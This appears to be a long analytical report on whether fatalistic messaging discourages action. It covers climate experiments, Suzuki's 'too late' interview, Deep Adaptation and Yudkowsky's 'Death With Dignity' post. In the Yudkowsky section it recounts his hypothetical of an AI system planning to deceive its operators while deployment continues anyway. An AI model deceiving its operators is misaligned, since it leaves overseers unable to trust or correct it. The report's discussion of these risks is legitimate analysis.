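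The original paper gives good reason to be more cautious. Three other interventions also appeared to reduce tree planting, including the letter to a future generation and a friendly appeal to work together, neither of which is gloomy. All four took a long time to complete, and the tree task came last, so participants may have run out of time or patience. When the researchers adjusted for time spent on each intervention, some of the reductions remained, but five other interventions now appeared to increase planting. The adjusted results are still uncertain, because people who spend longer on a message may differ from those who hurry through it.

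The megastudy gives fairly strong evidence that a gloomy message doesn't get people to make an effort, but weak evidence that it makes them feel helpless. A better test of helplessness would use messages of equal length and then ask people whether they thought planting trees would help.

The results also offer some support for emphasising collective efficacy. A message about effective collective action increased policy support among people with moderate to high belief in climate change, while the doom-and-gloom message did not. Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues (2026), in *A megastudy of behavioral interventions*, tested ways of increasing public, political and financial advocacy, which is closer to what campaigners want than a tree-planting task. The Stanford Daily covered the research under the headline *Collective climate action is driven by positive messaging, Stanford research finds*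 (2026), but Goldwert told the newspaper that the best intervention depends on the outcome and the audience.

### Older disputes about dire and hopeful messages

Psychologists had argued about gloomy climate messages for years before these megastudies. Rode and Ditto (2021) describe some who called for more optimism and others who thought targeting emotions was ineffective because people respond to climate change so differently.

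Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer made the best-known case against gloomy climate messages in *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011). They started from the idea that many people need to believe the world is fair. A warning that global warming will hurt children, who did nothing to cause it, threatens this belief. Feinberg and Willer proposed that people protect the belief by doubting that the warming is real, and then become less willing to do anything about it.

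In their first experiment, the researchers measured 97 Berkeley undergraduates' belief in a just world beforehand, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows*. The students then read a news article that ended with either apocalyptic consequences or possible solutions, such as technology to cut carbon emissions. The same organisation's *global warming warnings can backfire* reports that those who read about solutions were more open to believing in global warming.

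Feinberg and Willer recruited 45 people online for the second experiment, which Kaplan describes in *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism*. Half of them unscrambled sentences such as "Somehow justice will always prevail", which were meant to strengthen their belief in a just world. The other half unscrambled sentences with the opposite message. Everyone then watched two frightening campaign videos, one of which showed a train speeding towards a small girl. The first group was 29 per cent more sceptical than the second and 21 per cent less willing to reduce their carbon footprint.

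The second experiment shows at most that people who believe in a just world respond worse to frightening videos. It does not show that a frightening video works less well than a milder one, because everyone watched the same videos. It was also far too small. With about 22 people in each group, it could reliably detect only differences of about 0.85 standard deviations or more, nearly three times the average effect of fear appeals in health experiments. When a study this small finds a significant effect, it is likely to overestimate the effect's size.

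Willer and Feinberg came to share some of these doubts. In *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change*, Willer, Abeles and colleagues (2021) called the original studies underpowered (too small to detect effects of a plausible size) and proposed replications with 6,860 people. According to their summary, the original finding was that, among people with a strong belief in a just world, dire messages increased scepticism when they presented the problem as unsolvable and reduced it when they presented the problem as solvable. If that is right, scepticism increased because the messages offered no solution, not because they were frightening. The summary gives no results from the proposed replications.

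All four members of that team later worked on a larger project, *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026). The researchers first ran five replications with 3,216 people and found only limited evidence that three highly cited strategies persuade people. The abstract doesn't name the strategies, so the result cannot be counted for or against the just-world theory.

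The team then tested the ten most-cited strategies on 13,544 Americans. Six improved several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points, and none increased donations to environmental causes. The effects varied little by party, which makes it less likely that messages that persuade one side usually backfire on the other. However, party is only a rough guide to whether someone believes in climate change.

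In 2016 Matthew Hornsey and Kelly Fielding reported that a hopeful message about progress in cutting carbon emissions weakened people's motivation to help. *Emotional responses to climate change information and their effects on policy support* (2023) cites their work as evidence that messages about solutions can reduce fear, and its own results suggest how a hopeful message might weaken motivation. In this American experiment, researchers showed 3,023 people either no video or a short video on one aspect of climate change: its causes, the scientific consensus, its impacts or its solutions. The solutions video increased hope but reduced guilt, anger, sadness and fear. The impacts video increased sadness and reduced hope.

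People who felt more hope, sadness, anger or fear tended to support climate policies more strongly. A message can therefore strengthen one motive while weakening another, and the total effect may be close to zero. However, the researchers assigned the videos at random but not the emotions, so people who already favour climate policy may react more strongly to anything about the subject.

*Hopium or empowering hope?* (2023), a meta-analysis of 46 sets of results, found no sign that hope reduces engagement, except possibly when it rests on denial or comes from messages framed around the status quo. News that emissions are already coming under control may belong with these exceptions, because it suggests that other people are solving the problem. The meta-analysis found only partial and inconclusive evidence that increasing hope makes people more engaged.

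Witte's model fits both disputes because a dire warning may not offer people a remedy, and a hopeful message can make the danger seem too small to act on.

### Fear and dread

Other evidence about emotions comes from surveys, which show only correlations. Scimex's *Hope, fear, and guilt* describes a survey of 16,605 Americans conducted between 2010 and 2022. Guilt and anger were most strongly associated with support for policies that would cost people money, such as a petrol tax. People who feel guilty or angry presumably think that they or others could have acted differently, which does not fit easily with the belief that nothing can be done.

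In *Fear motivates and dread stalls*, Gradidge (2026) distinguished fear from dread among 418 British participants in the 63-country study. At the end of the survey, participants rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they felt each of ten emotions at that moment. Those who felt more fear supported climate policies more, while those who felt more dread supported them less. Neither emotion predicted belief in climate change or the number of trees people planted.

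Gradidge interprets dread as an intense form of fear, which may make people defensive where ordinary fear would motivate them. This resembles Diamond and Bachman's distinction between nuclear concern and nuclear despair. However, they defined despair by what pupils expected to happen to humanity, whereas the British participants reported how they felt in general, so their dread might have been unrelated to climate change.

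The associations were also small. With the other emotions held equal, an extra 10 points of fear was associated with about 11 more points of policy support, on a scale that ran to 900, and an extra 10 points of dread with about 14 fewer. If both rose by 10 points, as they often would together, the model would predict a fall of 3 points.

Opposite results for two such similar feelings can easily arise by chance. The p-values were 0.032 for fear and 0.01 for dread, and neither would be significant after a Bonferroni correction for testing ten emotions. Participants had also just read one of the study's messages or the control passage and done the tree task, which could have affected how they felt. The finding is a good reason to measure dread separately in a future experiment, but it isn't evidence that messages that cause dread reduce policy support.

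### Messages that suggest it is too late

In three American experiments from 2020, researchers tested how a climate appeal should end. The third is the closest climate research comes to testing a despair message. The first two, with 200 and 449 people, compared an optimistic ending with a pessimistic one that still allowed for turning things around. The pessimistic ending made climate change seem slightly more dangerous. On a scale from 0 to 7, the average perceived risk was 5.7 against 5.2 in the first experiment, a borderline result, and 5.6 against 5.2 in the second.

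In the third experiment, the researchers recruited 1,115 people from a nationally representative panel and added a fatalistic ending suggesting that it was too late. They then asked how strongly people agreed that their own actions influence climate change. The answers hardly differed between the optimistic, pessimistic and fatalistic endings (p = 0.76).

The researchers nevertheless concluded that bleak endings, even fatalistic ones, increase people's belief that their actions matter. They reasoned that both bleak endings were more emotionally intense than the optimistic one, and that people who found the appeal more intense were more likely to hold this belief. But people who already believe their actions matter may well find a climate appeal more moving, in which case the intensity did not produce the belief. The direct comparison of the endings is more trustworthy, and it shows no effect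 in either direction.

The fatalistic ending also probably did not make anyone feel that it was too late. Participants rated how positively the appeal ended, giving averages of 4.5 for the optimistic version, 3.4 for the pessimistic one and 3.0 for the fatalistic one. They barely noticed the difference between hearing that disaster was likely and hearing that it was too late. The main outcome was also a belief about one's own influence, so the experiment provides little evidence about policy support and none about collective efficacy.

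Another American experiment did measure policy support. Researchers surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,760 people about the Inflation Reduction Act, a 2022 law that included $369 billion to fight climate change. Some participants read a preamble that the researchers called fatalistic. Some also read a version that credited the law to President Biden and the Democrats. The preamble reduced support for the law among Independents, but not among Democrats or Republicans. The party labels reduced support among Republicans and Independents.

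The preamble was alarming but not clearly fatalistic. It warned that climate change "may soon outpace our ability to adapt" and described "a mass extinction of our own making". "May soon" leaves some time to act, and people might still be able to limit warming that they could not adapt to. The text then described a law that could help the United States cut its emissions by 40 per cent from 2005 levels by the end of the decade. By the definitions used here, this was an alarm message followed by a partial remedy. The researchers associated fatalism more with dread, which they described as a deep and lasting fear, than with the claim that action is useless.

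The preamble may still have led Independents to despair, but they could also have decided that a law of rebates and tax credits was too weak a response to a mass extinction, in which case they might have wanted a much stronger law. The survey included a statement that the Act did not do enough to reduce the threat, which might have helped to separate these explanations, but the researchers dropped it because its double negative had probably confused people.

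The result for Independents could also be a fluke. If the preamble had no effect on anyone, three separate tests at the usual 5 per cent level would produce at least one significant result about 14 per cent of the time. The finding needs replication, although Independents may well be easier to sway than committed partisans.

Making success seem less likely doesn't necessarily reduce support. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) had 1,654 American parents read about two versions of 2050, one after strong climate policies and one after weak ones. One group read a factual report. The other two read letters written by an AI system, either in the voice of a stranger or in the voice of their own child as an adult. The letters made the better future seem less likely than the report did, but policy support was almost identical in all three groups.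 The share of parents who gave their 50-cent bonus to a tree-planting charity was 3 to 4 percentage points higher among those who read letters, but this difference was not statistically significant.

These results are only suggestive about despair, because the finding about likelihood came from an exploratory analysis and no letter told parents that the better future was out of reach. The main analysis also left out nearly a third of the eligible participants because they had not opened both scenarios. It kept 659 people who read the report but only 515 and 480 in the two letter groups, so the groups may have differed in ways other than what they read.

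*Climate Doom and Policy Support* (Bilén, Sundemo and Löfgren, 2025) is a registered plan for a much larger trial, which would survey 10,000 Americans. Some participants would learn scientists' projections of the impacts of climate change, and others would learn these along with projections of economic and population growth. The outcomes include emotions, support for moderate and drastic policies, approval of civil disobedience, and whether participants keep a bonus or use it to reduce carbon emissions.

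The researchers predicted that the projected impacts alone would increase support for moderate measures and leave support for drastic ones unchanged. They expected the projections of growth to reduce support for drastic measures, such as a ban on fossil fuels. They think some Americans favour such measures partly because they expect a poorer and emptier world than scientists do. If so, a gloomy view of the future would be increasing policy support instead of undermining it. The trial would not show the effect of telling the public that action is useless, because neither message makes that claim. The team scheduled the first wave for November and December 2025 and the end of the trial for January 2027, and had published no results by early December 2026.

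## Public figures who said it was too late to stop climate change

On 2 July 2025 the Canadian news site iPolitics published an interview with David Suzuki under a headline stating that the fight against climate change was lost. Suzuki, then 89, had presented science programmes on Canadian television for more than 40 years and co-founded a well-known environmental charity. Many Canadians who heard this message had watched him since childhood, whereas experiments usually test bleak messages from strangers.

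### What Suzuki said was lost

David Suzuki told iPolitics, "I've never said this before to the media, but it's too late." Years earlier, in The Canadian Encyclopedia's *David Suzuki interview*, he had said that "nobody's got the right to say it's too late", citing Nelson Mandela, who kept hope through a long imprisonment.

Two weeks after the iPolitics interview, Suzuki published a column titled *Is it too late to escape climate catastrophe?* He did not apologize for the remark but told readers not to give up hope. He thought the world had missed its chance in 1988, when the first international climate conference met, and that it might now be too late for gradual change. He wrote that further warming was certain, but that people had the means to slow and eventually cap it and could still leave their "destructive path". By this report's definitions, the headline was a despair message and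 the column was an alarm message.

Suzuki was still bleak about the climate, as iPolitics had reported. In the same column, he warned that the world was heading for at least 3 °C of warming by 2100, which could make the planet uninhabitable for humans. Earlier that month he had told CBC News, "The science says that we're done for," in remarks that Caribbean Focus reprinted.

Suzuki based much of his case on planetary boundaries, nine limits that the scientist Johan Rockström and colleagues proposed as a safe operating space for humanity. Suzuki says people have crossed seven of them. He later treated these boundaries as tipping points in an interview quoted by the Western Standard, a news site hostile to him. The two differ because crossing a boundary raises the risk of serious harm, while passing a tipping point sets off a change that is hard to reverse. Suzuki has lost faith in governments,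 but his column also mentions that an international agreement has partly solved one of the nine problems, the thinning of the ozone layer.

The main change in David Suzuki's outlook was his loss of faith in politics. Stringer-Holden (2025), in *No, David Suzuki hasn't given up on the climate fight*, reported that he was still looking for solutions but had stopped waiting for governments to adopt them. Suzuki described urging a member of parliament to seek support from other parties, but the politician said he was worried about the next election. Suzuki now advised environmental groups to help local communities become as self-sufficient as possible. He said people should find out which of their neighbours would need help in an emergency, who had a generator and where to get water.

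This advice gives people something they can easily do, which is what Witte's model recommends. But it prepares them for floods and fires and does little to prevent further warming. If environmental groups followed it literally and stopped lobbying, governments would face less pressure to cut emissions even if nobody had become apathetic. The atomic scientists had a similar problem when the Americans they had frightened concluded that the country needed a bigger arsenal.

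Suzuki himself did not follow the advice that literally. In February 2026 he told an audience of 1,000 that "we have to continue to reduce our emissions" (MacDougall, *David Suzuki offers words of wisdom, action and hope*). That September he again criticised the prime minister, Mark Carney, for a shift on climate policy (Murray, 2026, *David Suzuki says Mark Carney is driving Canada 'into a ditch'*).

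### How campaigners replied

Many campaigners shared Suzuki's frustration but disagreed about whether he should have said it was too late. In *Is Suzuki right that it's 'too late'?*, the climate campaigner Seth Klein quotes a colleague who called the interview irresponsible, and Devika Shah, a funder of environmental groups, who thought Suzuki had voiced what many of them privately felt. Klein had to explain the headline to his 10-year-old son, who had seen it on a laptop.

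Klein himself said it "both is and isn't too late". He accepted that countries had missed their goal of limiting warming to 1.5 °C, but said they could still prevent 2 °C, and that each increment of warming they avoided would save lives. Climate damage keeps growing with temperature, whereas infection in the economists' model of fatalism is all-or-nothing. Missing one climate target therefore doesn't remove the reason to aim for the next.

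Greenpeace accepted Suzuki's diagnosis but feared that people would become apathetic if one of the loudest voices in Canadian environmentalism said it was too late. It called for collective action and government policy, such as public transport, renewable energy and support for workers leaving the fossil fuel industry. It also objected to Suzuki's call for "massive lifestyle changes", because people who already struggle to pay for rent and food can't make them alone.

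Greenpeace stated as fact that headlines such as "We're doomed" create paralysis rather than urgency, but the climate experiments neither establish this nor rule it out. Some commenters on its article said Suzuki's statement had made them feel validated or given them a sense of urgency, while another warned that "that kind of thinking leads to non-action". The comments are weak evidence of how many people have given up on climate change, because those people are unlikely to comment on a Greenpeace article.

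In *Climate fatalism is just as wrong as climate denial*, Joshi (2025) raised a different worry, that fossil fuel companies and the governments friendly to them use fatalism as a tactic. If voters think nothing can stop the warming, a government can more easily justify approving a new gas field. On this view, a despair message can do harm even if it discourages no campaigners, because opponents of climate policy can quote it.

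Some supporters saw the interview as a call to action. In *Suzuki Fears It's "Too Late" to Change Current Climate Trajectory*, Ritchie (2025), a volunteer writing for a Canadian environmental group's magazine, took Suzuki to mean that some catastrophic heating was now unavoidable. Ritchie urged readers to make emergency plans with their neighbours and speed up the shift to renewable energy.

### What the Canadian survey found

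*Are Canadians Climate Doomers?* (Ross, 2025) reports a nationally representative survey of 1,431 people, carried out between 28 August and 3 September 2025, eight weeks after the interview. About 18 per cent (roughly 260 people) recalled the "it's too late" headline. Of those, 54 per cent, or about one Canadian in ten, discussed it with people in their community, most often with frustration, helplessness and anxiety.

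Greenpeace feared helplessness, but talking about a problem is also a form of engagement. Discussion might spread helplessness to other people, or it might lead them to act together. The survey did not follow respondents over time, so it does not show which happened.

The survey also cannot show that the interview changed anyone's behaviour. The researchers had no answers from the same people before July, so they could not tell who had become more fatalistic. They did not choose at random who saw the headline. People who follow climate news closely were more likely to see it, and many of them were probably already anxious. Canada also had severe wildfires that summer, and its governments were retreating from climate policies, so people had other reasons to feel helpless. Some respondents who had often heard Suzuki warn about the climate may have falsely remembered seeing the headline.

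An earlier survey might not have helped much. If the headline had persuaded one in ten of those who recalled it that action was pointless, the national share of people with that view would have risen by only 1.8 percentage points, usually too little to detect with two surveys of this size. Researchers would need to follow the same people over time, or randomly assign some to see the interview.

The survey is better evidence of how common fatalism is. Between 11 and 12 per cent of respondents thought that climate action no longer mattered, but the average guess among all respondents was that 42 per cent of Canadians thought so. People asked to guess percentages tend to overestimate small groups of every kind, which may explain part of the gap.

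The overestimate could still do harm, because someone who thinks that four in ten of their neighbours have given up has less reason to expect a campaign to succeed, much as in Akesson and colleagues' extended model of social distancing. An interview like Suzuki's could discourage people without convincing them that it is too late, by making them think that many others are convinced. Telling Canadians the true figure might counteract this, although the survey did not test that either.

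### Deep Adaptation

In July 2018 Jem Bendell, a professor of sustainability leadership at the University of Cumbria in England, went much further than Suzuki. His paper *Deep adaptation* (Bendell, 2018) started from the view that climate change had made society's collapse inevitable in the near term. Resilience's *Deep adaptation, post-sustainability and the possibility of societal collapse* (2019) quotes him summarizing the outlook as "inevitable collapse, probable catastrophe and possible extinction".

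Bendell wrote in the paper that reviewers for an academic journal had rejected it. By another account, they asked for major revisions, and he chose instead to publish it through his university's Institute for Leadership and Sustainability. In a letter to the journal's editor, he expressed compassion for anyone who had to read the paper.

Bendell's paper started a movement, which suggests that despair messages don't always make people give up. He proposed that people ask what they most want to keep (resilience), what they should let go of (relinquishment) and what older ways of living they could bring back (restoration). In 2019 he founded the Deep Adaptation Forum, where people who expected collapse could support one another. His institute reported that people had downloaded the paper more than 200,000 times by February 2019 and that it had inspired some leaders of Extinction Rebellion (IFLAS,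 2019).

Extinction Rebellion is a protest movement that began in Britain and uses non-violent civil disobedience to demand action on climate change. Its founders had begun organising before Bendell's paper appeared, but the paper may have influenced leaders and recruits. Bendell was among the first academics to sign a public letter supporting the movement's launch in October 2018. One of its mottoes, "Hope dies, Action begins", is close to his message. But the movement demanded that Britain cut its net greenhouse gas emissions to zero by 2025, which makes little sense unless cutting emissions can still prevent something terrible. Many of its members could therefore share Bendell's grief without accepting that nothing could be done.

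Bendell anticipated the objection that talk of collapse would make people apathetic. He wrote that mature students he had asked to consider collapse inevitable had not become apathetic or depressed, and that in a supportive setting many had become more creative about what to do next. This is Bendell's own observation of students who discussed the idea together with a teacher. Someone who reads the same claim alone may react differently.

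In the paper's second edition, Bendell wrote that it had influenced hundreds of thousands of people to reconsider their lives and work. That is hard to verify, because download counts don't show whether people finished the paper or changed anything after reading it. Surveys of people in Deep Adaptation groups miss the readers whom the paper drove away, and activists' stories about Helen Caldicott's speeches have the same weakness.

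Scientists and activists also disputed Bendell's central claim. The climate scientist Michael Mann said there was no credible evidence that near-term collapse was inevitable, and that Bendell's view would lead to the same inaction as denying climate change. In July 2020 Thomas Nicholas, Galen Hall and Colleen Schmidt published a longer critique on the website openDemocracy. They argued that Bendell had exaggerated the evidence for runaway warming, including the threat from Arctic methane, and that his fatalism could damage the climate movement.

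Bendell defended his outlook but softened the paper's claim when he revised it later that month. He acknowledged that he had not proved collapse inevitable and described a movement that included people who thought it merely likely. Telling people that collapse is likely, rather than inevitable, leaves much more room for prevention. PESA Agora's *Against deep adaptation (for geo-communism) in critiquing Jem Bendell* criticizes him on political grounds instead, and its writer found only "sad passions" in his essays.

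The movement's growth is good evidence that some people will organise after hearing that disaster is nearly certain. They seem to have needed other people to talk to and a new goal they could still reach. The growth isn't evidence that this message was more effective than a hopeful one, because nobody knows how many of the same people would have joined a campaign that told them they could still prevent collapse.

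### Scientists who expected governments to fail

In 2024 the Guardian asked 843 senior authors and editors of reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, how much warming they expected. Of the 380 who replied, 77 per cent expected at least 2.5 °C by 2100, and only 6 per cent thought the world would stay within 1.5 °C. More than half did not reply, and the most worried scientists may have been the most likely to respond.

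These forecasts were pessimistic because the scientists doubted that governments would cut emissions fast enough, not because they doubted that cuts would limit warming. When the Guardian asked why the world was not acting faster, nearly three-quarters of the scientists blamed a lack of political will.

Some of the scientists described their own despair. Ruth Cerezo-Mota, a climate modeller in Mexico, said it was sometimes almost impossible not to feel "hopeless and broken". Henri Waisman, a policy researcher in France, described moments of despair, but said he kept going by remembering how much progress countries had made since 2005 and that every tenth of a degree mattered.

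Later that year three climate researchers, Lisa Schipper, Shobha Maharaj and Gretta Pecl, defended scientists who spoke about their feelings. They argued in the journal Nature Climate Change that emotion does not make a scientist less objective and that researchers should not have to hide it. Their argument concerns honesty and scientists' wellbeing, and does not settle how the public reacts. A listener might take a scientist's grief as proof that the danger is real, or as a sign that experts have given up.

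### How common climate fatalism is

The share of people who count as fatalistic depends heavily on the question. Three surveys of Canadians gave very different results:

| What people said | Who answered | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Climate action no longer matters | 1,431 adults, 2025 (Ross) | 11–12% |
| They feel hopeless about climate change | 2,106 people, in a survey for the federal environment department | 37% |
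| Humanity is doomed | Young people, 2022 | Nearly half |

The Western Standard reported the second figure and Research2Reality the third. The samples differ in age and date, but much of the gap probably comes from the different questions. A person can feel hopeless on a bad day without deciding that action is useless. "Humanity is doomed" is a forecast, though young people may use the phrase loosely. In a 2021 survey led by the psychotherapist Caroline Hickman, 56 per cent of 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries agreed that humanity is doomed.

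Researchers also use the word "doom" for different beliefs. Ross counted people as climate doomers if they thought action no longer mattered. University at Buffalo's *Study links climate anxiety to social media use* (2025) describes a survey of 1,400 American adults in which climate doom meant believing that climate change will cause social, political and economic systems to break down. A person could expect this breakdown on the present course and still believe that cutting emissions would prevent it.

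Both studies linked climate doom to social media. In the American survey, people who used social media more were more likely to feel both climate doom and ordinary distress about the climate. In the Canadian one, as many as 37 per cent of Bluesky users called themselves doomers. Social media might make people fatalistic, but people who are already fatalistic may also spend more time reading bad news online. Either way, anyone who judges public opinion from social media will probably overestimate how many people have given up. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Climate Justice, AI, and Technology* suggests that this could help explain why Canadians guessed 42 per cent.

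Re.Climate's *Unpacking Canadians' Contradictory Beliefs About Climate Change, Pipelines and Renewables* argues that Canadians who lack reliable information and feel alone in their concern have adopted doomism to cope. That may be true of some Canadians, but if only about one in nine is a doomer, most of those who do nothing about climate change must have another reason.

Distrust of governments seems to be far more common than fatalism. In the survey of young Canadians, 71 per cent were angry about their government's climate policies and 69 per cent felt abandoned. People who are angry with a government for failing to act presumably believe that it could have acted and that this would have helped. They may expect the same disaster as fatalists do, but they have a reason to vote, protest or sue.

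A survey could separate the two groups by asking how likely governments are to cut emissions quickly, and then how much difference it would make if they did. Suzuki was pessimistic about the first and fairly hopeful about the second, but "it's too late" could have meant either that governments were unlikely to act quickly or that acting would make little difference.

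## Yudkowsky's 2022 declaration and morale among alignment researchers

In a post published on 1 April 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky said he expected researchers to fail to make advanced AI safe and companies to build it anyway. Many of his readers worked on the problem, so he was telling them that their own efforts would almost certainly not be enough. His outlook was gloomier than David Suzuki's on climate change. Suzuki doubted that governments would act, but he still thought that cutting emissions would help.

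Yudkowsky is an American writer and researcher who co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000. According to a MIRI (2024) strategy update, the founders first wanted to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky decided that this was completely wrong, and from about 2003 the institute worked on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend. It began a new research push in 2017. In December 2020 its chief executive, Nate Soares, wrote that the push had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort.

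### What the post said and which parts were a joke

The post, titled "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy", appeared on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers discuss their work. Yudkowsky wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment, or even try very hard. He imagined a researcher at DeepMind, Google's AI lab, finding signs that a powerful system might be planning to deceive its operators. In his scenario, nobody would know how to build a system that wouldn't deceive them, and the managers would carry on because the evidence was uncertain and rivals were close behind. He thought that even if DeepMind and its competitor Anthropic both held back, Facebook's researchers would destroy the world perhaps a year later.

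Yudkowsky recognised that this outlook makes it hard to keep working, since "doubling our chances of survival will only take them from 0% to 0%". He suggested that people stop tying their emotions to survival and try instead to help humanity die with slightly more dignity. When an imaginary questioner asks whether dignity means giving up a hopeless fight, he answers, "Don't be ridiculous." He counted an act as dignified if it made survival more likely, however slightly. Research that might one day give a clearer warning would count, even if it would probably come too late.

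Yudkowsky acknowledged that he might be wrong. If AI turned out to be easier to control than he thought, he argued, people who had kept working on the real difficulties would be best placed to take advantage. He warned readers not to count on this, because surprises in a hard engineering problem usually make it harder.

Yudkowsky's 2022 post is a despair message, but in it he also urged people to keep trying. Like Jem Bendell, he offered them a smaller goal they could still reach.

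The post's April 1 date confused many people. Near the end, the questioner asks whether the post is an April Fool's joke, and Yudkowsky replies, "Why, of course!" A colleague at MIRI later explained, in a comment that Yudkowsky and Soares endorsed, that only the title and this last answer were jokes. Yudkowsky believed the rest, although "0%" was not literal. MIRI had not given up on reducing the risk, and it did not require its staff to think in terms of dignity.

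Not everyone at MIRI shared Yudkowsky's estimate, either. The same colleague had surveyed its researchers about a year earlier, and the five who replied put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 66, 70, 70, 96 and 98 per cent.

### Measuring progress in log odds

Yudkowsky measured dignity by the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival, with each doubling of the odds adding one unit, which he called a bit of dignity. Raising the probability of survival from 1 to 2 per cent roughly doubles the odds, from 1:99 to 2:98. Raising it from 50 to 67 per cent also doubles them, from 1:1 to about 2:1. The two improvements therefore add about the same amount of dignity, although the first adds 1 percentage point to the chance of survival and the second adds 17.

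| Chance of survival | After the odds double | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1 points |
| 1% | 2.0% | 1.0 point |
| 10% | 18.2% | 8.2 points |
| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 points |
| 90% | 94.7% | 4.7 points |

The measure can sustain effort because small contributions may add up. Suppose the chance of survival starts at 0.1 per cent and ten projects each double the odds. The first project adds only 0.1 percentage points, but after all ten the chance is 51 per cent. It would be 34 per cent if any one of them had not happened, so the first project did as much good as the last. Someone who looked only at the change in probability after the first project might have given up too early.

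But this works only if the other nine projects also succeed. If none do, the first project raises the chance of survival only from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent.

Log odds can also mislead someone who is choosing what to work on, because the value of an action depends on how many percentage points it adds to the chance of survival. If two dangers are equally terrible, raising the chance of surviving one from 50 to 67 per cent is worth about 17 times as much as raising the chance of surviving the other from 1 to 2 per cent. A person who counts bits of dignity would value the two equally.

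One reader pointed out that averaging log odds can favour the worse of two plans. Suppose a risky plan is equally likely to leave humanity with a 0.1 per cent or a 1 per cent chance of survival, while a safe plan gives 0.5 per cent. The risky plan is better overall, at 0.55 per cent. But averaging the log odds rates it about the same as a certain 0.32 per cent, so the rule picks the safe plan, under which everyone is more likely to die. The rule could even discourage people from finding out how bad things are, because learning whether the chance is 0.1 or 1 per cent would, on average, lower the log odds.

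Yudkowsky replied that log odds were a guide for the short term. A gambler who expects many more bets should risk only part of their money on each, even though one huge bet might have a better average return. He agreed that the probability of survival is what matters in the long term.

Yudkowsky's account of his own work follows probability more closely than log odds. He wrote that he had worked hardest when survival seemed about 50 per cent likely, because effort mattered most then, and had burned himself out to some degree. Now that the chance looked far lower, he was taking some time off and trying a little less hard. In log odds, doubling the odds of survival would have been worth as much as before. Measuring progress this way may help people who would otherwise stop altogether, but it evidently did not keep the work feeling as urgent to Yudkowsky.

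### The case for saying it

Yudkowsky's main argument was that if good people lied to keep others calm, nobody could trust what they said, and they would be unable to coordinate if a real chance of survival appeared. He had tried for a while to avoid alarming people, and he didn't think it had worked.

Yudkowsky also wanted to protect readers from wishful thinking. Someone with a plan that probably won't work may decide to assume that it will, because otherwise everyone is dead. He objected that people rarely stop at one such assumption. If someone makes three independent assumptions, each with a one in ten chance of being true, they are planning for a situation that has a one in a thousand chance of being real. They may also take money and talent from work that would be useful in the far more likely case that at least one assumption is false.

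Yudkowsky meant the same reasoning to discourage rash acts by people who might think the approaching end of the world justified lying, theft or worse. He argued that such schemes would fail and would damage the reputation of everyone working on the problem, so it made no sense to give up one's ethics for them. He acknowledged that some readers might do unhelpful things after hearing that the situation was hopeless, but he still thought humanity was more likely to survive if people could discuss it openly.

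The argument about honesty doesn't depend on how the message affects morale, just as a doctor may have to tell a patient the truth even if the patient takes it badly. But the argument justifies saying only what the speaker has good reason to believe, and some readers complained that Yudkowsky had announced an extreme estimate without explaining why he had become more pessimistic. The MIRI colleague replied that the institute had been publishing long discussions to explain its reasoning, and that people shouldn't hold pessimistic forecasts to a higher standard than optimistic ones.

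Yudkowsky offered no data for his psychological claims about wishful thinking and rash acts. Despair might make people more cautious, as he hoped, but it could also convince them that they have nothing to lose. In the comments on the post, several readers proposed desperate schemes, including giving researchers methamphetamine and LSD. Yudkowsky and others argued against such ideas. The exchange suggests that the danger he described was real, but that his warning did not persuade everyone.

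### "Play to your outs"

*Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply published the same month, offered the best-known alternative. In the card game Magic: The Gathering, an out is a card that could still save a losing player. A good player who is far behind identifies their outs and plays as if they will draw one, instead of trying to lose by less.

One writer accepted Yudkowsky's strategy and objected only to his framing. For most people, "dying with dignity" brings to mind a terminally ill patient who has stopped fighting. The writer found this depressing and argued that people can hope for a good future while being realistic about the odds, just as a card player who knows that most draws lose can keep looking for the ones that don't until the game is over.

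Critics of the reply thought that it brought back the mistakes Yudkowsky had warned about:

- A card player can list the cards left in the deck, but nobody can list all the ways humanity might survive. Someone who thinks they have found the only way may ruin others that they haven't noticed.
- A hundred people who each play to a different out may work against one another.
- An out may not be worth its cost. A drastic plan that improves the chance of survival by 2 percentage points might be worth a great deal of harm, but one that improves it by 0.02 points might not.
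- People who accept early that they will probably die may stay calmer when the danger is close, which is when a clear head would matter most.

The writer answered that the shortage of people trying to come up with good plans was a bigger problem than people coming up with dangerous ones. Yudkowsky was very good at finding flaws in other people's plans, but the writer thought this did little to encourage new ones. As evidence, the writer mentioned a conversation the day before with a leading alignment researcher, whose motivation "had taken a hit" from Yudkowsky's constant talk of failure. One critic replied that a few people with dangerous plans could outweigh many with good ones, because doing great damage is much easier than solving the problem.

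The disagreement is partly about which readers to worry about. Yudkowsky was worried about readers who would fool themselves or do something reckless, while the person who replied was worried about readers who would stop trying. Either group could be large, but nobody measured them. The person who replied was sure only that "dying with dignity" was a bad frame for them personally. Another commenter suggested that people might need both approaches at different times. This commenter had gone through a period of mourning in 2017 and considered it important, but did not want to feel that way during daily tasks.

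### How readers reacted

Yudkowsky's post drew more than 500 comments, some from readers who were badly upset. One wrote that it had brought them to tears and guessed that 10 to 40 per cent of AI researchers were suffering similarly. Another asked why anyone had voted for it, since it would not make them happier or more productive. In the comments on a later article by Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, a reader said that even seeing the word "dignity" upset them. Soares apologised and suggested using a browser tool to replace the word with something sillier.

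Other readers said the post had motivated them. One said that it and a technical report on alignment had finally convinced them to work on the problem. Another thought that the prospect of their family dying soon would motivate them more than a well-paid job did. In a popular comment, one reader rejected Yudkowsky's framing as "tantamount to giving up" but was determined to keep fighting whatever the odds.

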